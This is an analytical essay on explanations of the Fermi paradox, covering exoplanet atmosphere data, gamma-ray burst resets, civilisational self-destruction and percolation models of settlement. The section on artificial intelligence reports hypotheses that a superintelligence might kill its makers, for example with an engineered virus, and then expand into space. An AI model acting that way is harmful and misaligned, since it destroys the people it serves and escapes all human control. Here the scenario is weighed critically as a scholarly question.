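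The James Webb Space Telescope can test this by measuring the heat given off by a planet's day side. An atmosphere can carry heat to the night side, so a planet with one may have a cooler day side than bare rock would. *GJ 3929 b as the First Complete Rocky Worlds DDT Data Set* (2026) reports that most of the strongly heated planets studied so far look like bare rock. A 500-hour survey of cooler ones is under way. *A Climate-Constrained Bayesian Inverse Method for JWST Rocky Exoplanet Eclipse Spectra* (2026) notes that, by May 2026, measurements had been published for nine planets with estimated temperatures below about 430°C. Most of these are still far too hot for life.

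The best-studied group is the seven Earth-sized planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1. Substantial atmospheres are unlikely on the two innermost planets, b and c. *Biosignature detectability on transiting habitable worlds with ELT/ANDES* (2026) adds that the data for planet d are evidence against a clear atmosphere like Earth's. Planet e, in the habitable zone, has no thick hydrogen atmosphere but could still have an atmosphere made mostly of nitrogen.

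Spots on the star make all this harder because they leave marks in the data that resemble gases. In *Detecting atmospheres in the presence of stellar contamination* (2026), such effects looked like methane in four observations of planet c, until the analysis left out the shorter wavelengths. This matters for the search for life because Watson proposed checking on oxygen by looking for methane in the same air.

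*Helium escaping from the atmosphere of a nearby rocky exoplanet* (Cherubim, Vissapragada and colleagues, July 2026) reports what would be the first evidence of an atmosphere on LHS 1140 b, a planet in the habitable zone of a red dwarf 49 light years away. The team saw helium absorb 1.24% of the starlight at one wavelength as the planet crossed its star in September 2024. They saw no helium absorption in 2025 and suggested that the helium's escape varies over time.

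Other astronomers then checked four Webb observations made between December 2023 and July 2026. Radica (2026), in *Strict Limits on Helium Absorption from LHS 1140 b*, found that each favoured no helium, by odds of between 4 to 1 and 12 to 1. *No Persistent Helium Absorption in LHS 1140 b* (2026) rejects a constant signal of the reported strength at 4.5 sigma. If the original signal came from the planet, it probably appears in only about a fifth of the planet's passages across the star. The star's own helium absorption also varies, which may explain some or all of the signal. The helium is therefore poor evidence for an atmosphere, though LHS 1140 b may well have one.

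If all red dwarf planets were airless, this would account for only a small part of the filter. Red dwarfs make up about three quarters of stars, so ruling out their planets would cut the number of habitable ones by about a factor of four. Airlessness would matter more to the hard-steps model, because it would be a good explanation for why we do not live around a long-lived red dwarf, which the model otherwise leaves unexplained. A thick, stable atmosphere on TRAPPIST-1 e would make that explanation less plausible, though the planet might be unfit for complex life for other reasons.

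Astronomers are much further from testing Stern and Gerya's factors. LHS 1140 b is slightly less dense than bare rock, and one explanation is that water makes up 9% to 19% of its mass. By Stern and Gerya's figures, the sea would cover nearly all the land on a planet of that size if water made up more than about 0.016% of its mass, so LHS 1140 b would have hundreds of times too much. Density measurements can reveal an extreme case like this, but they cannot distinguish a planet with as much water as the Earth from one with five times as much and no continents. To do that, astronomers would need to detect land directly, for example by tracking changes in a planet's colour and brightness as it rotates.

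## Galaxy-wide catastrophes that reset evolution

Even if intelligence evolves easily, the galaxy could be silent because something kept interrupting evolution until recently. In *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*, Annis (1999) proposed that the cause was gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, extremely bright flashes from collapsing massive stars or merging neutron stars. Annis assumed that every burst in our galaxy killed most land life on all its planets, so that intelligence had to start evolving again. As bursts became rarer, civilisations had enough time to arise between them. In this scenario, many should now be appearing at about the same time, and none has yet had time to reach us.

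Astronomers were detecting about 300 bursts a year from roughly a billion galaxies, or about one per galaxy every three million years. Annis supposed that the rate had fallen by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 2.5 billion years as star formation declined. The average gap between bursts in a galaxy would be about 220 million years today. Judging from Earth's history, Annis thought that land animals need about 100 million years to become complex enough for intelligence, and another 100 million to develop it. The gaps would therefore have become long enough only recently. Annis compared this to a phase transition, such as water freezing when the temperature falls below a threshold.

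The idea is attractive because it would explain why we find ourselves in a galaxy that is still empty but about to fill up. Ćirković added in *Cosmic Irony* that we could hardly have appeared much earlier, when bursts were too frequent, or much later, when others would have occupied the galaxy. Other disasters might contribute, such as comet showers or climate changes as the Sun crosses the galaxy's spiral arms.

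Vukotić and Ćirković (2007), in *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology*, simulated the proposal. Each planet needed between 10^8 and 10^16 years to produce intelligence, and each burst had a probability Q of resetting a given planet to the start. Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009), in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, ran a similar model with a million planets. The number of planets that had produced intelligence rose smoothly when Q was small, but when Q was close to 1 it rose in steps separated by plateaus of about a billion years. Ćirković and his colleagues argued that this result undermines Carter's argument for hard steps, which treats each planet's history as independent of the others.

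The condition for explaining the Fermi paradox is stricter, because any civilisations on an earlier step would have had a billion-year head start. If there are five bursts in a billion years and 10^10 habitable planets, we should expect only one planet to escape all five when Q is 0.99, but about 300 million when Q is 0.5.

### The timing this requires

Annis assumed that a civilisation takes about 100 million years to cross the galaxy. Suppose ten other civilisations arose at random times over the last billion years. Each had a one in ten chance of arising within the last 100 million years, so the chance that none has had time to reach us is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

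If resets confined all ten to the last 200 million years, the chance of silence would rise to 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. For an even chance, all ten would have to arise within about the last 107 million years, or the last 2.1 million using Hart's crossing time of two million years. The last reset must therefore have been long enough ago for humans to evolve, but recent enough that nobody else got far ahead of us.

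Random bursts are unlikely to have stopped every earlier civilisation from spreading, since some long gaps occur even when the average gap is short. Annis's model gives an expected total of about five gaps of at least 200 million years that began more than 300 million years ago, most of them within the last three billion years. This total is the sum, over past bursts, of the chance that such a gap followed. Civilisations that arose in any of these gaps would have had at least 100 million years to cross the galaxy. Many planets were probably old enough for civilisations to have arisen on them by then, since the median rocky planet is older than the Earth.

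### How much of the galaxy a burst can hit

Ćirković used John Scalo and Craig Wheeler's estimate that a gamma-ray burst is deadly to complex life up to 46,000 light years away, a range that would cover much of the galaxy. Scalo and Wheeler assumed a lethal dose one-thousandth of that used in most later studies. With the later threshold of 100 kilojoules per square metre, a typical burst is lethal only within about 3,300 light years, according to *The best place and time to live in the Milky Way* (Spinelli, Ghirlanda and colleagues, 2020).

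A bigger problem is that bursts come out in narrow jets. A typical jet extends about six degrees from its axis, so a pair pointing in opposite directions covers only about 1/180 of the sky. Even with unlimited range, such a burst would hit fewer than 1% of the galaxy's planets. This does not affect Annis's estimate of how often a given planet lies in a jet's path, because astronomers count only the bursts that point at us. But different bursts hit different planets at different times, so they cannot synchronise evolution across the galaxy. Cosmic rays from a burst might spread more widely, though the galaxy's magnetic field would also weaken their effect on any one planet.

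Finke and Razzaque (2024), in *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?*, suggest that GRB 221009A, the brightest burst on record, belongs to a separate, more dangerous population with unusually narrow jets. A burst like it could be lethal from 104,000 light years away, roughly the width of the galaxy, and every planet would be hit by one about every 500 million years. Such bursts could reach planets across the galaxy, but it would be even harder for them to reset evolution everywhere at once, because jets that extend only 0.8 degrees from their axis cover about one part in 10,000 of the sky.

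### The risk to a planet

A burst does most of its damage through the atmosphere. Gamma rays split nitrogen molecules, and the freed nitrogen reacts with oxygen to form nitric oxide, which destroys ozone. More of the star's ultraviolet light then reaches the ground, for up to about a decade. Piran and Jimenez (2014), in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe*, estimated the risk from long bursts, the kind that collapsing stars produce:

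| Dose (kilojoules per square metre) | Average ozone loss | Chance at Earth in 500 million years | Chance at Earth in 5 billion years | Share of the galaxy's planets hit in a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 95% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 100 | 91% | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 4% | 25% | 5% |

They treated the middle dose as life-threatening. By their figures, 60% of planets avoid that dose for a billion years. That would leave six billion of Totani's 10 billion habitable planets undisturbed for five times as long as Annis thought intelligence needs to evolve.

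The risk varies with position because stars are more crowded near the centre. Piran and Jimenez estimated that the chance of a lethal burst in a billion years is above 95% in the inner galaxy. Their abstract gives this figure for the region within 13,000 light years of the centre, but their main text gives it for the region within 6,500. They found that the risk was low only beyond about 33,000 light years, and the Earth is about 28,000 light years out. They also concluded that life like the Earth's could not have survived anywhere in the universe until about five billion years ago, and suggested that bursts might help explain the Fermi paradox. But five billion years is still fifty times Annis's crossing time.

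Spinelli and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which parts of the galaxy are safe. Long bursts seem to come mainly from stars with few elements heavier than helium, and such stars now form mostly in the outer galaxy. After allowing for this, the team found that the safest region over the last four billion years was between 6,500 and 26,000 light years from the centre. In the last 500 million years, the outskirts suffered two to five lethal long bursts, while the expected number of lethal events of all kinds near the Earth was about 1.3. *On the "Galactic Habitable Zone"* goes further and suggests that the galaxy is so rich in heavy elements that it has probably had almost no bursts for several billion years.

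None of these rates is high enough for what Annis proposed. Even with 1.3 lethal events every 500 million years, a planet has about a 60% chance of avoiding one in any given 200 million years.

### Whether a burst can reset life

A burst would have to be very close to sterilise a planet. Sloan, Batista and Loeb argued in 2017 that the hardiest animals, such as tardigrades, would survive any event that did not boil the oceans. The estimated chance of a sterilising burst is below one in ten million per planet per billion years, so bursts would sterilise fewer than a thousand of the galaxy's 10^10 habitable planets in that time.

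Annis's argument only requires gamma-ray bursts to kill life on land, but even this looks difficult. Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability*, point out that shallow water stops nearly all the gamma rays, and that a burst usually ends before the planet's rotation can expose more than about half of its surface. Using reconstructions of the continents over the last 540 million years, they calculated that the chance of a randomly aimed burst directly hitting 90% of the land was never more than 5.8%.

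Ozone loss affects the whole planet, but water and soil also block ultraviolet light. Before about 550 million years ago, the Earth had no lasting ozone layer for a burst to destroy, and life already survived without one. Our ancestors left the water about 350 to 375 million years ago and spent much of the age of the dinosaurs in burrows or active only at night. Sade and colleagues therefore estimate that a burst could have killed them directly during a total of 100 to 200 million years. Even with 200 million years of exposure, a planet with a similar history should expect more than 1.5 lethal bursts in that time only if it lies within about 3,900 light years of the galactic centre.

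This may be too reassuring, since animals that escaped the ultraviolet light could still have starved when the plants and plankton died. Sade and colleagues leave that question open, but argue that other animals would have taken over, setting evolution back by no more than about 100 million years. Bursts would then have to come every 100 to 200 million years to keep delaying the evolution of intelligence, and they conclude that bursts contribute little to explaining the Fermi paradox.

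### Resets compared with hard steps

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall compared the two explanations in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. To represent resets without hard steps, they modelled five evolutionary steps that each take about a tenth of a planet's habitable lifetime. Without catastrophes, 97% of planets would complete all five in time. They then added catastrophes that undid the last three steps and became rarer over time.

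In the model, the first two steps, which catastrophes could not undo, came early and quickly. But on Earth, complex cells took more than a billion years to appear, and complex animals took about another billion. Both began in the sea, where bursts do little harm, so resets do not explain the delays. The date at which intelligence appeared also varied widely in the model. Some planets should produce intelligence hundreds of millions of years before others, enough time to settle the galaxy even at the slow pace Annis assumed.

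Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall found that hard steps crowd together between disasters when early life is fragile, and the same can happen to later steps. A disaster can kill every large-brained animal but spare other land vertebrates, or kill every land vertebrate but spare other complex life. More advanced life is therefore vulnerable to more kinds of disaster, so on the rare planets that produce observers, the steps come progressively closer together. This might explain why animals, land vertebrates, large brains and language all appeared in roughly the last 15% of life's history, even if several of them were hard steps. Carter's original model would allow only one or two hard steps in that time. But this version of the catastrophe hypothesis explains the silence by the rarity of intelligence, and no longer needs the galaxy's civilisations to appear together.

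### Testing the proposal

Adrian Melott and colleagues suggested in 2004 that a gamma-ray burst caused the late Ordovician extinction, about 445 million years ago. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* describes this cause as unproven, but notes that lunar soil may preserve a record that could settle the question.

Confirmation would show that bursts can cause mass extinctions, but it would also create a problem for Annis's hypothesis. If that burst was the galaxy's last reset, planets have had 445 million years to recover. Civilisations that needed only 200 million years to emerge could have arisen 245 million years ago, leaving them more than twice the time needed to cross the galaxy. A more recent galaxy-wide reset would fit the hypothesis better, but it would have to appear in the Earth's record.

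Older fossils could provide stronger evidence. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that if bursts had been holding back intelligence, fossils might show that vertebrates colonised the land early and were repeatedly wiped out. Instead, vertebrates first appear on land about 340 to 350 million years ago. Animals large enough to carry a human-sized brain have existed for hundreds of millions of years, but there is no sign that extinctions repeatedly interrupted the growth of brains towards that size.

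Astronomers can improve estimates of burst rates by measuring how strongly bursts favour stars poor in heavy elements. The narrow-jet population will be harder to confirm. Finke and Razzaque calculate that one more burst of similar brightness would probably be enough to confirm it, but that we should expect to wait about 120 years for one.

The proposal also predicts where complex life should be. Ćirković expected more advanced life in the outer part of the galaxy's habitable region, where bursts and supernovae would be rarer. The burst rates of Spinelli and colleagues instead favour planets closer to the galactic centre than the Earth is. Supernovae, planet formation and the time available for evolution also matter. In *The Habitability of our Evolving Galaxy*, Gowanlock and Morrison (2018) found that models differ on whether the most favourable region is most of the galactic disc, a ring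 around the Sun's orbit, or the outskirts. Finding complex life in one of these regions would therefore be weak evidence for resets unless astronomers had already settled the burst rates.

Comparing planets around stars of very different ages would be a cleaner test of whether resets controlled evolution. If they did, land life should be at a similar stage on all these planets, provided they had been habitable for long enough before the last reset. Without resets, life on older planets should generally be more advanced. Detecting oxygen would not distinguish the two cases, because photosynthesis in the sea would continue after a burst. Astronomers would need to detect life on land, and Sade and colleagues consider it an open question whether a telescope could tell a planet with thriving land life from one where life is mostly in the water or underground.

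## Civilisations that destroy themselves or die out

If the early steps are easy and nothing keeps resetting them, explaining the silence requires a late filter, which stops civilisations between our present stage and settling other star systems. It has to stop nearly all of them, even though they evolved on different planets. It also has to act before they spread to several star systems, because a war or plague in one system would not reach colonies light years away, and the survivors could resettle the empty planets.

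### How short their lives would have to be

Suppose a million civilisations have reached our stage, and expansion becomes irreversible once a civilisation has lasted 10,000 years. Under the reliability formula, there is even a 5% chance of silence only if each civilisation's chance of lasting that long is no more than about 3 in a million. If a civilisation has the same risk of ending each year, its chance of lasting t years is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the mean lifetime. Setting e^(−10,000/τ) equal to 3 in a million gives a mean lifetime of about 790 years, or an annual risk of about 0.13%.

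That risk is not outlandish, and it depends little on the number of civilisations. Even with 10^15 of them, the mean lifetime would only have to fall to about 300 years. The time they need to expand matters more. If civilisations are safe after 1,000 years, the mean lifetime has to be under 80 years, which is about as long as humans have had nuclear weapons.

The weak point is the assumption that every civilisation runs the same risk and that the risk never falls. If 1% of civilisations run a tenth of the usual risk, about 2,800 in a million last 10,000 years instead of 3. The same problem arises if older civilisations are safer. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) cites work that applies Lindy's law, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. Suppose all civilisations last at least a century, and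 the number of survivors then halves each time their age doubles. Most die out early, but 1% still reach 10,000 years, which is thousands of times too many.

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, derive a limit on lifetimes from the silence itself. They write the number of civilisations that exist at one time as

N = N_EH × f × L / L_s

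N_EH is the number of Earth-like habitable planets in the galaxy, f is the share of them that ever produce a technological civilisation, L is how long a civilisation lasts, and L_s is how long a planet supports life. The example assumes a million planets, each habitable for 5 billion years, all of which produce a civilisation. If no more than one civilisation exists at a time, L can be at most 5,000 years.

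The result depends heavily on setting f to 1, which leaves no room for hard steps. Rahvar and Rouhani justify this by life's early start on Earth and evolution's general tendency to produce more complex organisms. If only one planet in a thousand produces a civilisation, the limit rises to 5 million years. The limit depends just as much on the number of planets. They consider 10^5 to 10^7 planets plausible, which gives limits from 50,000 years down to 500. With Totani's 10^10 planets, the limit would be six months. Humans have had industrial technology for about 200 years, so it would be more sensible to give up f = 1 than to accept that limit.

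The silence doesn't strictly require N to be one or less, either. Rahvar and Rouhani calculate that two civilisations with ships travelling at a tenth of light speed would need about 200,000 years to find each other, and they accept that lifetimes of 5,000 to 100,000 years are compatible with a lack of contact. They also argue, mistakenly, that we can see the galaxy's whole history over the past 100,000 years and should therefore be receiving any broadcast from that time now. We see each star at only one moment in its past. If a civilisation 50,000 light years away broadcast from 60,000 to 55,000 years ago, its last signals passed the Earth 5,000 years ago.

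However, a mean lifetime of 5,000 years is too long to prevent expansion. If the risk of dying out were constant, about 135,000 out of a million civilisations would last at least 10,000 years.

### Nuclear war

Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, estimates how long a civilisation might survive with nuclear weapons. The study, published in August 2026, lists seven close calls between 1950 and 1991, including the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and one since, when Russia mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack in 1995. The annual risk of nuclear war is the number of known incidents per year, divided by the share of incidents that are on record, and multiplied by the chance that an incident leads to war. Alfano had to assume the last two numbers, and did so in three ways. The bottom row of the table extends each Cold War risk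 to 10,000 years:

| | Optimistic | Moderate | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents on record | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that an incident leads to war | 0.4% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Annual risk during the Cold War | 0.11% | 0.38% | 1.6% |
| Median time to war (years) | 609 | 184 | 45 |
| Share that avoid war for 10,000 years | 11 in a million | under 1 in 10^16 | under 1 in 10^67 |

If every civilisation lived through a permanent Cold War, and every nuclear war permanently ended a civilisation, nuclear war could come close to explaining the silence by itself. Neither condition seems likely. Alfano assumes that the risk since 1991 has averaged about 29% of the Cold War level. On that assumption, about 4% of civilisations would avoid nuclear war for 10,000 years in the optimistic scenario.

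Alfano says that eight incidents are too few to estimate the risk from data, and that the results mainly reflect the assumptions. When uncertainty in all the assumptions is included, the moderate scenario gives a median survival time of 161 years, with a 90% range from 11 to 2,181. If that range reflects real differences between civilisations, 5% of them have a median survival time of at least 2,181 years, and at least 2,000 in a million civilisations would last 10,000 years. If it instead reflects our uncertainty about a risk that all civilisations share, nuclear war could still stop nearly all of them, but something would have to make the risk the same everywhere.

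The estimates of nuclear war risk apply to rival powers that keep missiles ready to launch on warning, have unreliable warning systems, leave the decision to a few people and communicate badly in a crisis. A species with one government might avoid these conditions. Alfano does not claim that nuclear war is the Great Filter.

The estimates also assume that every nuclear war ends detectable technology. If only half of wars do, the median survival time doubles. To act as a filter, a war must also prevent recovery, since a society that recovers after even 100,000 years still has plenty of time to settle the galaxy. As Hanson noted, the war would probably also have to happen before people had spread through their own solar system.

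Short lifetimes do more to explain a lack of radio signals. By Alfano's figures, the number of civilisations we could detect at any time would fall by a factor of about 6,200 if they lasted 161 years instead of a million.

### Running out of resources

A civilisation might instead exhaust its planet's resources. Blanco and colleagues modelled ten possible futures for human civilisation over the next 1,000 years. In each, society starts with a stock of resources and collapses if the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. After a dormant period, part of the stock returns and growth resumes.

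In the scenario with the fastest depletion, the first stock of resources lasts 240 years. After each collapse, society is dormant for a century, then restarts with a tenth of the original stock, which lasts 24 years. Society is active about 38% of the time, the lowest share in the study. Blanco and colleagues suggest that such interruptions could explain why we detect no signals, but being active 38% of the time would reduce the number of signals by less than a factor of three.

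In the same scenario, repeated collapse is a better candidate for a filter. Each collapse destroys 80% of society's technology, and 24 years is too short to rebuild it. After three collapses, technology never again exceeds about a fifth of its starting level. A species in this cycle might survive for millions of years without reaching another star. However, Blanco and colleagues chose the numbers to fit each story rather than taking them from historical data, and society never collapses in two of their ten futures, which is too many exceptions for a filter.

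Wong and Bartlett proposed a more general mechanism in 2022. They argued that growth speeds up as societies get larger, so crises arrive at ever shorter intervals until a civilisation either collapses or deliberately gives up growth, and in both cases it does not expand into space. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that the evidence for accelerating growth comes from cities, and that whole civilisations may be better at controlling it. They also point out that past collapses were local. When the Western Roman Empire fell, for example, the Eastern one flourished. Their objection succeeds even if most civilisations burn out, because only some need to manage their growth.

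### Falling birth rates

*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes that intelligent species stop having enough children. The world's fertility rate fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan extends the trend until the rate settles at 1.35 in the 2200s. In this projection, the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls to 10 million by 2549 and drops below 10,000 around the year 3000. If the rate settled at 0.6, the population would drop below 10,000 by 2434.

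Dougan gives four reasons to expect low birth rates in civilisations elsewhere. A species that builds a civilisation will be at the top of its food chain, and such animals tend to have few offspring. Medicine will keep more of its young alive, contraception will let it choose how many to have, and a comfortable life will offer alternatives to raising them. This explanation applies at least as widely as nuclear war, since it doesn't depend on politics.

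The projection reaches extinction because it applies one average to everyone. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to communities that grow by 1% a year, even after some of their children leave, while everyone else declines by 1.5% a year. If the total starts at 8 billion, the growing communities become the majority after about 280 years, and the total never falls below about 250 million. Hanson made the general point in 1998 that the creatures whose purposes lead to the most reproduction end up dominating the future. He thought preventing this would take something like a world government that controlled births.

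Dougan replies that no advanced economy has reversed its falling birth rate. But this evidence covers only a few decades of national averages, and selection among communities would take centuries to show up in them. Depopulation is also slow. In Dougan's main projection, the human population takes more than 500 years to fall to 10 million, which may be long enough to launch a self-replicating probe.

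### Artificial intelligence

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) argues that civilisations develop dangerous AI before they can live on more than one planet. AI improves quickly because it depends mostly on computing, while spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and the harshness of space. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within decades, but self-sustaining settlements on other planets may take centuries.

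Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilisation. Rival groups might put AI in charge of weapons, and its speed could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. Or a superintelligence might decide its makers were a nuisance and kill them, perhaps with an engineered virus. Garrett therefore expects civilisations to last 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other terms of the Drake equation, one civilisation appears every century, so only one or two exist at any time.

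Even if only one civilisation arose every century, there would have been 100 million over ten billion years. For even a 5% chance that none of them expanded, no more than about three could be expected to expand on average, so disaster would have to strike practically every civilisation before it expanded. If civilisations face a constant risk that gives them a mean lifetime of 200 years, but become safe after 300 years, 22% of them, or 22 million, would survive to become safe.

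A bigger problem is that the AI might itself expand into space. In *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, Gregory Lewis argues that if civilisations like ours were usually wiped out by their own AI, we should see the AI, or it should already have wiped us out too. An AI that replaced its makers would still have their technology, and machines are better suited to long voyages than animals are. Garrett concedes that machine civilisations would be well adapted to space travel.

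Garrett answers that the disaster may destroy the machines as well. This works for an AI-driven nuclear war that happens early enough, but not for a superintelligence that deliberately kills its makers and carries on. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a filter that acts after self-replicating probes exist can't explain the silence, and that the probes need AI. For Garrett's answer to work, AI must therefore become able to bring down a civilisation, and be destroyed with it, before it can run a mine and a rocket factory without help. This timing is a form of fine-tuning, and the interval may be short. Garrett expects AI to speed up spaceflight, and in June 2026 SpaceX unveiled a design for an AI data centre in orbit.

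Perhaps the machines don't spread, even if they survive. Dougan suggests that they remain tools and stop working when their makers die out, and infers from the silence that machines never become conscious. But Tipler's probes don't need consciousness to copy themselves, only instructions that someone gave them before dying. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, discusses Sergey Popov's suggestion that rational AI would advise against expansion because its main motives are prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that expansion is also insurance against local disasters and takes little energy, since a ten-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed carries only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. Popov's suggestion would explain the silence only if every machine civilisation decided against expanding, although Ivliev thinks that those that did expand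 might be hard to see.

AI could be dangerous without being the Great Filter. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* gives the example of a universe in which a planet has a one in 10^100 chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of surviving AI. AI would be the greatest danger such a species faced, but it would explain almost none of the silence. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, treats the danger from AI as anti-correlated with the danger from a Great Filter still ahead of us. If something else destroys nearly every civilisation at our stage, it will probably destroy us before our AI can.

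### Whether one danger could stop everyone

Hanson thinks that biology accounts for most of the filter and social explanations for only a small part. Self-destruction could account for much more only if it followed from situations like ours with "very high reliability", and Hanson found that those who proposed this explanation gave no reason to expect that. Sagan and Newman, for example, had argued that civilisations either destroy themselves or lose their aggression and desire for territory. Hanson replied that there is no known link between being warlike and wanting to colonise, and that selection would bring colonisers back wherever people were still free to differ.

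Even if only a small part of the filter lies ahead of us, it could be a disaster. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, calculates that if 10% of a filter of 20 orders of magnitude lies ahead, which is two orders of magnitude, our chance of expanding is below 1%.

The best argument for a larger late filter is that physics is the same everywhere. Alfano suggests that the technologies that make a civilisation detectable are closely related to those that let it destroy itself. If every route to interstellar travel passes through a discovery that lets a small group, or a single careless experiment, ruin a planet, civilisations would fail for the same reason at about the same stage. None could learn from the others, and the number of civilisations that had existed would not matter, as with a physical limit on interstellar travel.

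If we learned that a million civilisations had reached our stage, a common trap would explain their absence much better than a million separate accidents. But it is hard to name one. Nuclear weapons don't qualify, since humans have survived 80 years with them, and AI would explain the absence only if the AI were destroyed too. A discovery humans haven't made yet avoids these objections only because nobody can examine it.

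*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests instead that the filter is just the low probability of surviving many dangers. If there are ten, and each stops 72% of the civilisations that face it, only about 3 in a million survive them all. But the outcomes are unlikely to be independent, because a society that handles one danger carefully will probably handle the next carefully too. If 1% of civilisations have a 90% chance of surviving each danger, about 3,500 in a million of all civilisations survive all ten.

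### Looking for evidence of short lives

The most direct evidence that civilisations die out would be their ruins. Astronomers can detect a broadcast only if it reaches Earth while they are listening, but, as *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) notes, they can find an artefact long after its makers have gone. Alfano suggests looking for planets whose air still contains traces of past industry.

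Such traces would be rare if they fade quickly. At Garrett's rate of one new civilisation a century, traces that last 10,000 years would exist around about 100 stars at a time, or one in a billion. A structure that lasted 100 million years would be ten thousand times easier to find, but a civilisation that died after 200 years would probably not have built one. Failing to find ruins is therefore weak evidence against a late filter, but finding many ruins and no living civilisations would be strong evidence for one, provided the builders had died. *SETI's blind spot* (2026) argues that fast-advancing civilisations may soon abandon the technologies we can detect, so an abandoned transmitter might only mean that its owners had switched to better technology.

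The ages of any civilisations we detect would also be informative. If a constant risk keeps the mean lifetime below 790 years, only about 3 in a million of the civilisations alive at any time are more than 10,000 years old. A single signal from an older one would therefore be strong evidence against this version of the filter. But astronomers would have to work out the sender's age, rule out an automatic beacon that had outlived its builders, and allow for the possibility that older civilisations are easier to detect because they have more powerful transmitters.

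The estimates we have of humanity's own risk are a poor test of this explanation. At the 0.13% annual risk that the filter requires, we had a 90% chance of getting through the first 80 years of the nuclear age, compared with 100% at a negligible risk, so our survival is barely evidence for one over the other. Alfano adds that the record of close calls may make the danger look smaller than it was, since nobody would be left to list a crisis that killed everyone. Even a precise estimate for humanity would describe only one civilisation, and the explanation depends on how much the others differ from it.

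## Slow, patchy or hidden settlement of the galaxy

Civilisations might also survive and spread beyond their home systems without our noticing, because they spread too slowly, leave large regions empty, or stay hidden.

### Whether starships are too slow or too expensive

Stephen Ashworth estimated that a ship carrying 10,000 people at a twentieth of light speed would use about as much energy as 900 billion people spread across a solar system produce in six years. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), who cite this estimate in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, think such energy requirements might deter every civilisation, however many there are. But the same energy would bring about 150 billion of Ivliev's ten-kilogram probes to 1% of light speed, ignoring energy losses. The energy requirement is therefore a much better explanation for the absence of colonists than for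 the absence of machines.

Population growth might also limit expansion. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) describes a calculation by Colin McInnes. If a population grows at a rate g per year inside a sphere that expands at speed v, its density rises once the radius passes 3v/g. With 1% growth, that radius is 300 light years even if the settlers travel at the speed of light, and an expansion that started on Earth would reach it in about 8,000 years. At a more realistic 5% of light speed, Wiley puts the limit at 15 light years.

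*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that fast-growing civilisations collapse, while slower-growing ones may exist unseen. However, a civilisation can let its newest colonies grow quickly and hold the population steady wherever resources run short. McInnes conceded that such a civilisation could fill the galaxy in a few million years.

Even very slow ships could settle the galaxy, because stars move. They typically drift past their neighbours at about 30 kilometres a second, and the fastest reach about 100, so a settled star carries its colonists towards new targets. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculate that settlement would cross the galaxy in at most 300 million years, however slow or short-ranged the ships were. Going from one settled system to a hundred billion takes about 36 doublings, so even one doubling every 270 million years would fill the galaxy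 within ten billion years. Slow travel therefore explains the silence only if settlements also die out or stop sending ships.

### A percolation model

Geoffrey Landis, who worked at NASA's Lewis Research Center, wanted an explanation that didn't require all civilisations to behave alike. His model appeared in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the proceedings of a symposium, and in a journal article in 1998. It uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through a porous material. The model works as follows:

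1. A civilisation can reach only the N suitable stars within a maximum distance.
2. If it wants to expand, it settles all of these that are still empty.
3. Each colony develops its own culture. With probability P it becomes a settler and repeats step 2. Otherwise it stays at home for good.
4. Nobody can take over a system that is already occupied.

Landis expected colonies to become independent because messages between stars take years and a colony would need centuries to build ships of its own. Many colonies might never try to build any. Freeman Dyson had estimated that one kind of starship would cost about as much as a country's annual output and take 200 years to travel four light years.

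The outcome depends on whether P is above a critical value. On a simple cubic lattice, where every star has six neighbours, this value is about 0.311. Below it, stay-at-home colonies eventually enclose every expansion. At half the critical value, a civilisation would found fewer than 30 colonies on average. Above the critical value, an expansion can continue indefinitely but leaves gaps surrounded by stay-at-home colonies. Close to the critical value, both settled and empty regions can be extremely large.

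Well above the critical value, the gaps are small and rare. The chance that all six neighbours of a star stay at home is (1 − P)^6, which is 9% if P is a third, 1.6% if it is a half, and 0.006% if it is 0.8. (Landis gives P^N for this chance, but that would make gaps more common as colonies became keener to expand.)

Landis guessed that N is about 5, the number of suitable Sun-like stars within 30 light years. He set P at a third because humans seemed equally likely to destroy themselves, survive without expanding, or reach the stars. He noted that these guesses put the galaxy close to the critical value.

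The result is very sensitive to the ships' range, because the number of stars within reach grows with its cube. If stars are scattered at random, an expansion can continue indefinitely once each settler has an average of about 2.7 other settlers within range. Applying this to Landis's count of suitable stars gives:

| Range (light years) | Suitable stars within range | Critical value of P |
|---|---|---|
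| 30 | 5 | 0.55 |
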